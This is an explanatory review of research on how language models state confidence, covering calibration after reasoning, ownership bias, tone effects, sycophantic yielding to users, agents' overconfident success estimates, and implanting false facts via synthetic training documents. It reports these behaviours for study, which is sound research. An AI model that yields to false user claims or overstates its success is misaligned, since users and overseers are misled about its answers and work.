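Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence as a number before reasoning and again after answering. During training, each model attempted every maths problem 32 times. The target for the first number was the share of those attempts that were right, and the target for the second was 1 if the attempt it followed was right and 0 if it was wrong.

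On new maths problems, the smaller model's later number had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best version trained to state only one number. For the larger model, the ECEs were nearly equal, at 0.022 and 0.023, but the two-number version had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.51, close to chance, for the single-number version.

Swapping the two training targets worsened both models' calibration on all three unfamiliar question sets. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the smaller model's ECE rose from 0.30 to 0.53. On maths, however, the swap slightly lowered the smaller model's ECE, from 0.028 to 0.024.

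Finlay and colleagues don't apply the averaging test, but they give average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Weighting these by accuracy gives the overall averages:

| Questions | Model | Before reasoning | After answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 7B | 75% | 77% | 78% |
| Graduate-level science | 7B | 52% | 43% | 38% |
| Trivia | 7B | 59% | 71% | 63% |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 37% | 35% | 5% |
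| Maths | 30B | 93% | 83% | 82% |
| Graduate-level science | 30B | 89% | 59% | 58% |
| Trivia | 30B | 89% | 68% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 88% | 45% | 5% |

The smaller model comes close to passing on maths and SimpleQA. Its two confidence figures are near its accuracy on maths but about 30 points too high on SimpleQA. This check is weaker than repeating each question, because rises on some questions can cancel falls on others.

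The larger model fails on every set of questions. Its stated confidence before reasoning is around 90% whatever the questions, and the confidence it states afterward is always closer to its accuracy, so the error is mostly in the earlier number. Training may have contributed, because Finlay and colleagues trained the smaller model on the earlier number alone for 400 steps but the larger one for only 100, and they chose the final version of each model by how well the later number did.

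Part of the change in the larger model's confidence still depends on the answer. On SimpleQA, its confidence fell by 34 points when the answer was right and by 43 when it was wrong. The nine-point difference comes from something in the reasoning or the answer. Most of the rest is a general drop that anyone who knew the model could have predicted before it started reasoning.

### What reasoning adds to confidence in an answer

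Most models haven't been trained in this way. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary reasoning models judge their answers better than non-reasoning models do. It compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning models from the same families. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of trivia and four of harder multiple-choice questions. It then put its confidence in each answer into one of ten classes, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Both kinds of model wrote out steps first, but the reasoning models were much more likely to try alternatives and backtrack.

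In all these cases, the model stated its confidence after answering, so the statements concern the same kind of claim but differ in the reasoning behind it. Yoon and colleagues found that the reasoning models were better calibrated than the non-reasoning models in 33 of 36 comparisons. On one trivia set, the expected calibration error was 0.129 for Qwen2.5 and 0.042 for a reasoning model built on it, although their accuracy was almost the same.

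The count of 33 is slightly too high, because the full results include one more comparison in which the reasoning model had the higher ECE. The figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are also identical to three decimal places on all six sets, which is probably a copying error. The reasoning models did better in enough of the comparisons that these two problems don't change the overall result.

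Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the models at 10% intervals in their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence class. On trivia, the reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned, while their accuracy hardly changed. The non-reasoning models showed no such trend.

To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, they removed some of it from one model's text and asked that model for its answer and confidence again. These are the results on the same trivia set, where accuracy stayed between 70% and 73%:

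| Reasoning given to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage on its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning hurt calibration the most, leaving it slightly worse than it was with no reasoning. This makes sense because the remaining text supported only the final answer, without the doubts and rival answers that had helped indicate whether it was right.

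Another model, GPT-4.1, deleted or rephrased the hedges in the reasoning and kept the rest of the content as close to the original as it could. The tested model then became overconfident, which more than doubled its ECE, yet its AUROC improved. Almost all its reports were now either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were mostly right. Removing the hedges therefore raised the model's confidence even though the facts in the reasoning stayed much the same. This wasn't purely an effect of tone, because a "maybe" can also carry information, for instance that the model only weakly associates a name with an event.

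### When confidence rises faster than accuracy

When Yoon and colleagues made models reason longer by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning, calibration didn't reliably improve.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE rose much more. This is likely because a model can work out a physics answer but not an obscure date it never learned. Extra reasoning about the date adds little information, but it can still make the answer look better supported.

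Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Between low and high effort, the ECE on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This is weaker evidence than the SimpleQA result, because they selected only questions the model got wrong. If more effort makes a model more accurate overall, its confidence should rise too, including on some questions it still gets wrong.

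Two other studies tell us less about this question than their titles suggest. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident with a larger reasoning budget. But the model had to guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to a statement, rather than judge its own answer. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, predicted that calibration error would fall and then rise as reasoning got longer. But when they tested a small Llama model on 47 trick questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that average confidence was more than 25 points above accuracy at every level. These results can't both be right, because ECE is never smaller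 than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

One proposed mechanism is that reasoning text converges on an answer, which makes the words of that answer more probable before the model writes them. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) argues for this in models that handle images as well as text. When those models set the length of their own reasoning, however, longer reasoning went with lower confidence, probably because harder questions take longer. We therefore can't infer from this correlation how confidence would change if someone made a model reason for longer on the same question.

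*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested a consequence of the averaging rule. If a model's updates are coherent, its current belief shouldn't predict the next change in that belief. Models reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper, and GPT-4o read the reasoning and estimated how strongly the model believed the claim at each step. With coherent updates, a line fitted to the changes against current beliefs should be flat.

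The slope was positive in 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning, and averaged 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for opinions. With a slope of 0.10, the gap between two claims that start 20 points apart grows by two points at each step. Steeper slopes went with less accurate forecasts. Some of the effect could be stylistic, because written arguments often open neutrally and end firmly, and GPT-4o worked only from the prose. The slope also misses some failures, because it would still be zero if every belief rose by 20 points.

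### Confidence during long tasks

The averaging test is especially useful for long tasks, where a researcher can ask for confidence several times. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. Separate copies of each model estimated the chance of success before the work, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. These are the average estimates:

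| Model | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The copies saw different material but all predicted the same 100 outcomes, so the averages in each row would have stayed about the same if the copies had used their information well. For GPT and Claude, the estimates before and after nearly match, and both are about twice the actual success rate. Someone who asked only at those two points would see consistent estimates and miss the drop in between.

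The drop in confidence during the work wasn't a useful warning of failure. Confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts, apart from a weak tendency for Claude's to fall slightly more when it succeeded. The drop may have occurred because unfinished code looks like failing code. The wording could also have contributed, because the prompt used during the work was about signs of confusion, while the one used afterwards was for a review of the finished code.

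Barkan and colleagues found drift in the opposite direction when they asked each model about its own progress after every step of similar tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. The models and tasks differed from those of Kaddour and colleagues, which may explain the opposite result. Another possible cause is that Barkan and colleagues questioned the model doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues questioned a separate copy.

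### Revisions, errors and artifacts

A change in a model's confidence after it reasons is not in itself a form artifact, because the claim and the available information have both changed, and so the comparison fails two of the three checks. The change is a revision based on new information to the extent that it depends on what the model found while reasoning, such as that its calculation matches none of the options. Across many questions, such revisions should favour right answers over wrong ones, as they did in both models that Finlay and colleagues trained.

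A predictable shift in confidence can't be a proper response to new information, but it may have nothing to do with the form of the question. The larger model's 43-point drop on SimpleQA seems to come from a bad forecast of its own ability. Mei and colleagues found that calibration error rose on the same questions, which looks like an error of judgement because they varied the amount of reasoning but kept the request for confidence the same.

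A researcher could test for a form artifact by giving fresh copies of a model the same finished reasoning and answer, but showing only half of them the confidence the model stated before reasoning. That earlier number came from the question alone, so it adds no evidence about the answer. If the copies that see "80%" give higher ratings than the copies that don't, the difference is a form artifact. The models that Finlay and colleagues trained always had the earlier number in view, which could explain some of the agreement between their confidence before and after reasoning.

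## Asking about the model's own answer, and the tone of the request

In an ordinary chat, the model answers and the user then asks how sure it is, so the answer appears in the model's own turn. A researcher can move the same answer into the user's turn and ask again.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared two versions of a request for confidence. They tested six open models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. In one version, the user's turn contained the question and its four options, the model's turn contained an answer, and the user then asked for confidence in that answer. In the other version, the user's turn contained the question, the options, the answer and the request for confidence. The researchers asked for confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven labels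 from "very low" to "very high".

All six models showed more confidence when the answer was in their own turn. The table gives the rises in percentage points:

| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
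| **Average** | **15.8** | **18.1** | **26.8** |

GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with rises of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The open models also showed it on maths problems, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without options, with average rises of between 7.5 and 19.6 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took the most probable number or label rather than letting the models write freely. They first corrected for how probable each one was without the question. A user might therefore see somewhat different numbers.

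The two prompts differ in wording as well as in the position of the answer. One refers to "your answer" and the other to "the answer". One begins with an instruction to answer a question, while the other introduces a question "(with answer)", which could suggest an answer key. The rises therefore reflect the combined effect of position and wording.

### Bias or inference

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an ownership bias. They suggest that the model trusts its own output because it assumes it wouldn't have given an answer without being confident in it. That assumption is reasonable for answers the model actually gave. In the main experiment, however, the researchers put each of the four options in the model's turn, one at a time, so three of every four "own" answers were wrong, and the model would never have given most of them.

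A model that takes the conversation as an accurate record could be reasoning sensibly from a false premise. Suppose someone has no idea which of four options is right. They should be 25% sure of an option picked at random, but 80% sure of one chosen by a respondent who gets 80% of such questions right. That difference is 55 points, so average rises of 16 to 27 points aren't excessive in themselves.

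Authorship should matter less to a model that can judge the question for itself. By Bayes' rule, learning that this respondent chose an option multiplies the odds that it is right by

$$\frac{P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{wrong})} = \frac{0.8}{0.2/3} = 12$$

if the respondent's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options. An option that looked 2% likely becomes about 20% likely, and one that looked 10% likely becomes 57% likely. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a cluster of wrong answers that received confidence close to zero in the user's turn and up to 60% in the model's. Depending on how close to zero they were, that rise is either far too large or about right. Even a factor of 12 is generous, because it treats the earlier answer as an independent second opinion, when it supposedly came from the same model.

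The differences between columns are better evidence that the form of the question affects confidence. If authorship is evidence about an answer, it should change confidence by roughly as much in labels as in P(True). But Qwen3 30B's confidence rose by 7 points in P(True) and 46 in labels, while Llama 3.1 70B had its largest rise in P(True). Differences between the scales may explain some of this, but a single inference about the answer can't easily produce opposite patterns in two models.

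Confidence was better calibrated when the answer was in the user's turn, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting it there. But the main experiment favoured this result, because the ratings were so high that almost anything that lowered them would have improved calibration. Exactly one of the four options is right, so the ratings for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the model's turn, and to between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's.

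Calibration also improved on the tasks with a single answer per question, so the method probably helps with overconfident models. It could make calibration worse in others. If 80% of a model's answers are right and its average confidence is 85%, an 18-point drop in confidence leaves it 13 points underconfident.

### Separating the two explanations

To tell bias from inference, researchers would have to vary separately which turn the answer appears in and who the prompt says wrote it, keeping the rest of the wording the same. A prompt can attribute an answer to the model without putting it in the model's turn. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt that labels an answer "Your previous answer".

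Researchers could also tell the model that a program drew the answer at random and inserted it. Authorship would then carry no information about whether the answer is correct, so if confidence is still higher when the answer appears in the model's turn, the difference is an artifact of the format. Researchers could instead tell the model that it gets 30%, 60% or 90% of such questions right. If the model is making a sensible inference from authorship, its extra confidence in its own answers should grow with that figure.

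Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to such a test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city and recorded the token probability of its choice. Then they asked for a final answer, using a prompt that either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx".

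The first probability already reflected what the model could work out about the city, so seeing its own choice should have given it no new information. Yet its final confidence was 21 points too high when the answer was visible, and almost exactly what it should have been when the answer was hidden. The rise disappeared when the prompt credited the answer to another model, so the mere presence of the answer in the text doesn't explain it.

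Simple copying doesn't explain it either. Another test asked the model which of two numbers was even, and the prompt sometimes presented a wrong answer as the model's own. The model abandoned these wrong answers 74.5% of the time, but its real answers, which were right, only 8.8% of the time.

This is fairly good evidence of bias, but it concerns token probability. To test stated confidence in a comparable way, researchers would need to use an answer the model actually gave and ask it to state a number both with and without that answer in view.

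### Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks

A prompt can also change confidence without referring to the answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models answered questions from eight classification tasks and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with the token probability of the chosen answer.

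Across individual questions, the model's stated confidence and the probability it gave its answer had an average correlation of only 0.135. The correlation rises to 0.48 when each combination of model, task and prompt is reduced to its averages on the two measures, but much of that comes from post-trained models having higher averages on both. Among post-trained models alone, the correlation between averages was about zero. A model that states higher confidence overall doesn't necessarily state higher confidence in the answers it gives higher probability.

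Zhang and colleagues then tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with short remarks added before the task. Some remarks were critical ("Your last answer was full of mistakes"), some approving ("Your last answer was perfect"), and some irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

| Remark | Average stated confidence, 0 to 10 | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
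| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tone of a prompt can inflate stated confidence, but their results for irrelevant remarks cast doubt on this. These remarks are a control, like the misspellings in Tjuatja and colleagues' survey experiments, and they raised confidence slightly more than criticism did. Only approval raised it noticeably more than the irrelevant remarks, by 0.15 points, and the study doesn't test whether that difference is more than chance.

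The rises are also small, at 2 to 4 percentage points. The weaker correlations matter more, since a general rise in confidence can't produce them. After each of the three kinds of remark, the stated numbers tracked the models' token probabilities less closely. Adding an instruction to make the stated number match those probabilities did not significantly change the average or the correlation.

The models didn't use criticism as evidence about their own ability, either. After being told "Your last answer was full of mistakes," they became slightly more confident in their next answer, when such evidence should have made them less confident.

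*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, found a much larger effect on hedging, but it didn't isolate tone. The gentle prompts invited the three small models to share caveats and the stern ones demanded "No maybes, no qualifiers", so the models may simply have been following instructions. The effect was mostly on matters of opinion. On factual questions, hedging averaged only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 4 when the prompt didn't mention it, so a demand could hardly lower it.

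### Asking the model to think again

Instead of asking for a number, a user can challenge an answer and see whether the model keeps it. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tried this on three models from 2024, with 187 yes-or-no questions about causes. They used a plain request to think again, a version which explained that they always ask for a double-check, and the same explained version after the model had stated its confidence. The table shows how often each model changed its answer:

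| Request | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17% | 61% | 87% |
| With explanation | 4% | 50% | 71% |
| With explanation, after stating confidence | 2% | 33% | 1% |

The drop between the first two rows could be reasonable. People more often question answers that look wrong, so a request to think again is some evidence of a mistake, and the explanation weakens that evidence. But Mistral's drop from 71% to 1% is hard to justify this way. Mistral gave a confidence of 95 or more for 86% of its answers, whether they were right or wrong, so its stated confidence added very little information.

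Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a model would keep its answer. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4 Turbo stated 100% confidence in every answer, yet it changed 88% of its answers after the plain request. Each question had two possible answers, so every change either corrected an error or introduced one. Accuracy fell from 66% to 45%.

Pawitan and Holmes also asked the models for their confidence again after they had reconsidered the questions about causes. GPT-4o then stated a confidence of 95 or more for 66% of its answers, up from 40%, although its accuracy was still 67%. It had kept most of its answers, and being asked to reconsider them seems to have raised its stated confidence.

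A statement of confidence can influence what a model does next even if the model didn't write it. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested nine open reasoning models that could either answer a question or call a tool for help. They inserted "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" at the end of a model's reasoning, then let it continue. The median difference in tool use between the two sentences was 20.6 percentage points. The changes matched tool use to what the models could solve alone only slightly better than random changes would have. The high number Mistral stated may have had a similar influence on what it did next.

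### Weighing a challenge

Newer models do take account of how accurate a challenger is said to be. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim's source was described as more accurate, including when the claim came as a challenge after the model had answered.

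Claude Opus 5 was much harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, but it also rejected many good corrections. In a test where half the claims were correct, Opus adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet did so 78% of the time. When the same claims came from a source described as reliable, the figures were 27% and 98%. An auditor who looks only at how often a model keeps its answer could mistake this resistance for well-founded confidence.

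These experiments record changes of answer. Kumaran and colleagues also measured how far confidence moved and compared it with Bayes' rule. Their second prompt could include advice from another model, which they had invented, with a stated accuracy *r*. If the first model gives its answer a probability *p* and the adviser prefers the other option, the new probability should be

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}$$

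With *p* at 80% and *r* at 70%, the rule gives a confidence of 63%, a fall of 17 points. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under the rule. In this example, that would lower its confidence to about 37%, and the model would change its answer. Supporting advice moved its confidence only about 10% further than it should have.

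The clearest sign of a mistake came from advice with a stated accuracy of 50%, which is no better than guessing on a question with two options. The model still ended up choosing the adviser's option more than half the time unless its original confidence was above about 77%.

Rudeness may also lower confidence. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, gave GPT-4o follow-ups that ranged from "Are you sure?" to "That is a stupid response!" and found that token probability fell after rude or challenging ones. This is compatible with the small rise that Zhang and colleagues found after criticism, because the criticism in that study came before the question and concerned earlier work, while these follow-ups challenged the answer itself.

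The size of the fall is hard to interpret. The measure tracks confidence in whatever answer the model gives after each challenge, which may be a new one. It also takes the geometric mean over a whole phrase, "The correct answer:" followed by the answer. If the four tokens before the answer are certain and the answer itself has a probability of 50%, the score is

$$(1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.5)^{1/5} \approx 0.87$$

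so even a large loss of confidence in the answer can look small.

### Agreement and consistency in people

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are less confident in an answer that comes from the user than in one presented as their own. This is the opposite of what *acquiescence*, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever a question asserts, would predict. They also contrast the result with sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with a user's views, but the user in their prompts never claims to believe the answer, so there is no view to agree with. When Shapira and colleagues had the user state a belief, models followed it more often than they followed the same unsupported claim from a neutral third party. A model could therefore favour its own answers and still give way to a user who disagrees.

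People sometimes agree out of politeness, but they have less reason to when the other person can't see the reply. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. The models don't seem to have been agreeing to please a reader, although training could have taught them to agree regardless of who is reading.

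People also defend answers they have already given, partly to avoid seeming inconsistent. Kumaran and colleagues compare their result to *choice-supportive bias*, the human tendency to favour an option because one has chosen it. This bias is hard to isolate in people because they remember both their choice and their reasons for it. Researchers can hide a model's real choice from it or insert a false one. If the model becomes more confident in an answer it never gave, the increase can't come from its reasons for choosing that answer.

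That still doesn't show that the overconfidence comes from trying to appear consistent. A private grader could help test this too. If a model were just as overconfident in its own answer when told that the grader would never see the earlier turn, that explanation would be unlikely.

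## When a confidence report counts as a belief

Wording, answer format and earlier remarks can all move a model's stated confidence. One possible conclusion is that the number doesn't report a belief at all. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A belief is a state that guides many behaviours, including what its holder says about it.
2. Reports of the same belief should therefore agree across question forms, as long as the claim, the available information and the stakes stay the same.
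3. Models' confidence reports don't agree across such forms.
4. So these reports don't report a belief.

Even if the argument works, it is only about reports. A model could have beliefs that its reports fail to express.

### What a belief has to do

Many philosophers think that beliefs guide behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version of this idea, in which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that belief were true. For example, someone who believes that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and wants to see more films by the same director will tend to look for Fincher's films.

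It is hard to explain a language model's actions by its beliefs and desires together, because it isn't clear that the model wants anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a bet reveals what people believe because they want the money, whereas a model never receives its winnings. They doubt that researchers can identify stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone, and propose looking for a representation of truth inside the network.

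They judge such a representation by four standards, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The standards also have rough counterparts for confidence reports:

| Standard | Requirement for a representation | Counterpart for a confidence report |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on subjects the model should know | Confidence is high for well-known truths and low for well-known falsehoods |
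| Coherence | It is consistent across rewordings and logical combinations | 90% for "Fincher directed it" goes with 10% for "Fincher didn't direct it" |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for every subject | 80% means the same for films as for diseases |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Decisions follow the confidence that the model reports |

No single standard is enough. For example, a model's representation of what most Westerners believe could be coherent, and right about most settled questions, without being the model's own view of what is true. When a model's stated confidence changes with the form of the question, that is mainly a failure of coherence, and it doesn't show how well the reports meet the other three standards.

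### Whether reports of a belief must agree

Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard includes something close to step 2, since rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the belief a researcher measures. But they require only enough coherence to make it useful to speak of beliefs, because people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

People would fail a strict version of the test, since Li, Hale and Moore's four measures of people's certainty barely correlated. Yet few would conclude that those people had no beliefs about their own performance. This is a good reason to reject the idea that belief requires perfect agreement, but it doesn't make the models' reports any more informative, and a single report from a person may be a poor measure too.

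Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) ask in *Are Language Models Rational?* whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all. Step 2 does not need such norms, because it can be treated as a condition on measurement. If two thermometers give different temperatures for the same room, at least one of them is wrong, even though norms of coherence don't apply to thermometers.

A belief might also be a range instead of a point. Suppose the evidence that a film runs for 139 minutes supports any confidence between 70% and 90%. One form might then produce 75% and another 88% without conflict. This allows for modest shifts, but not for a swing between 0% and 100% like the one Xia and colleagues found, because a range that wide rules nothing out.

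Finally, two formats may differ only in level, for example if a model's labels always come out 15 points lower than its numbers. A researcher could then convert one into the other, but would have to use the same conversion for every fact. If researchers could choose a different conversion for each fact, they could explain away any disagreement.

A more reasonable version of step 2 would therefore allow for random variation, some imprecision and a consistent conversion between scales. Even then, facts should fall in roughly the same order of confidence whichever form is used.

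### How far the reports disagree

The best evidence for step 3 comes from small models, in which Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.126 between confidence given as numbers and confidence given as labels. Evidence from larger models counts against it. For example, Kale found correlations of at least 0.84 between the answers to two wordings of a request for a number.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked four models for the probability that a patient had a given condition. In one version of the prompt, they added that squared error would determine the score, which rewards a respondent for stating the probability it actually believes. For GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, answers to the two versions differed about as much as repeated answers to the same version. Only Llama 4 Scout's answers differed substantially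 more.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a much broader test. They gave nine models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment will turn out. For each case, they collected 16 responses: one numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

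Twelve of the decisions came in three equivalent framings. For example, a model should act whenever the probability is above one-third if:

- the prompt sets 33% as the threshold for acting
- the prompt makes a missed case twice as costly as a false alarm
- acting is a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't

Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number per case, *z*, could account for all the responses. They treated *z* as the model's degree of belief and the stated probability as a noisy reading of it. For decisions, they used

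$$\log\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

with a separate α and β for each prompt. Since β is positive, a stronger belief always makes acting more likely. Together, α and β set the belief at which the model becomes more likely to act than not, so they can absorb a consistent difference in how the model uses each format.

To test this, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of a model's responses and used it to predict others. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. A single stated probability was nearly as useful as all the other responses together, and for the best models it provided over 90% of the predictive power above chance.

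Weaker models were less predictable and often needed a stronger belief to act when the decision was framed as a bet. The strongest models mostly did not show such framing effects. Step 3 is therefore mostly false for capable models on these tasks, though it seems true of the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested.

However, the tasks differ from recalling a fact. The prompt contains all the evidence about a patient, and that evidence may shift every response in the same direction. A question about a film's running time includes no such evidence, so the model has to estimate how reliable its recall is.

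### One belief, many constructions or neither

Smolin and Wilder's results fit the view that a model has one underlying confidence, which each way of asking measures with some error. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* similarly distinguishes a model's confidence function, meaning its actual degrees of belief, from the estimators researchers use to approximate it.

On this view, a model's stated probability can leave out some of the information behind its decisions. Yamin and colleagues tested for this by asking the models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the probability reflects all the model's information about the patient's risk, the decision should add no further information about that risk.

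Suppose a model states a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have the disease. The model diagnoses it in 20 patients, 12 of whom are ill. So 60% of the patients it diagnosed are ill, compared with 22.5% of the rest. Its decisions therefore distinguished between patients to whom it gave the same probability.

All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, most of them by a small margin. Adding the model's decision reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A model with a single belief could still fail, because if it rounds its number or the number varies randomly, its decision may follow the belief more closely than the number does.

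A related test is whether the models' decisions shift steadily towards diagnosis as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in only one. A model that passed both tests would behave like some roughly rational decision-maker who really held the stated belief, but Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

A different view is that the model constructs its confidence when someone asks, much as Zaller and Feldman think people construct opinions from whatever comes to mind. Smolin and Wilder found some support for this. They had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Each model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the reasoning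 must have helped form the estimate.

Successfully predicting a model's stated confidence can't show whether the model looks up a stored estimate or works out a new one each time, because new estimates made by the same method from the same evidence would be just as predictable. Evidence from inside a network is more helpful. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence around the point where it gives its answer, and retrieves the result when it has to state a number. So this model forms an estimate before it is asked about its confidence, though it might still construct a new one in every conversation.

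Keeling and Street defend a third position, which is **doubt that present methods measure any confidence**. They think researchers who attribute degrees of belief to models mean it literally, because many of them want models to be honest and not just to imitate a well-calibrated person. They consider it plausible that models have such states but find the evidence inconclusive. Each way of measuring them also has its own problem:

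- **Stated confidence** comes from random sampling, so even if the model has a degree of belief, chance affects which number it states.
- **Sampling agreement** depends on settings that the user chooses. One such setting, temperature, divides the model's raw scores for each token before they become probabilities. If two answers have probabilities of 75% and 25% at a temperature of 1, the first rises to 90% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 63% at a temperature of 2.
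- **Token probability** belongs to words. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 70% and "probably" 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one degree of belief. Equivalent questions also produce different probabilities, and it would be arbitrary to choose one as the model's real confidence.

The problem with stated confidence is the easiest to address, since a researcher can ask many times and average the results. For sampling agreement, Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and not otherwise altering the model's probabilities. But they find no good explanation for why agreement should then match the model's confidence. A person who is only 60% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club* might still name him every time they are asked.

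Smolin and Wilder's study answers part of this doubt, because a stated number that predicts 13 decisions measures something that matters for behaviour. That may not be enough for Keeling and Street, who think a degree of belief is a real mental state that causes behaviour. *z*, by contrast, is a quantity that an observer infers to predict behaviour. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

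### How deeply models hold implanted facts

Researchers usually don't know what a model believes before they ask. Implanting a false fact gives them some control over this. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, using 24 false claims that ranged from plausible news events to an inverse-cube law of gravity. They compared three methods:

- a system prompt, written to be as convincing as possible
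- direct edits to the parts of the network associated with a fact
- further training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true

To test whether a model used the claim, they gave the model tasks that depended on the claim but didn't mention it. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might be asked to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test whether the belief would last, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

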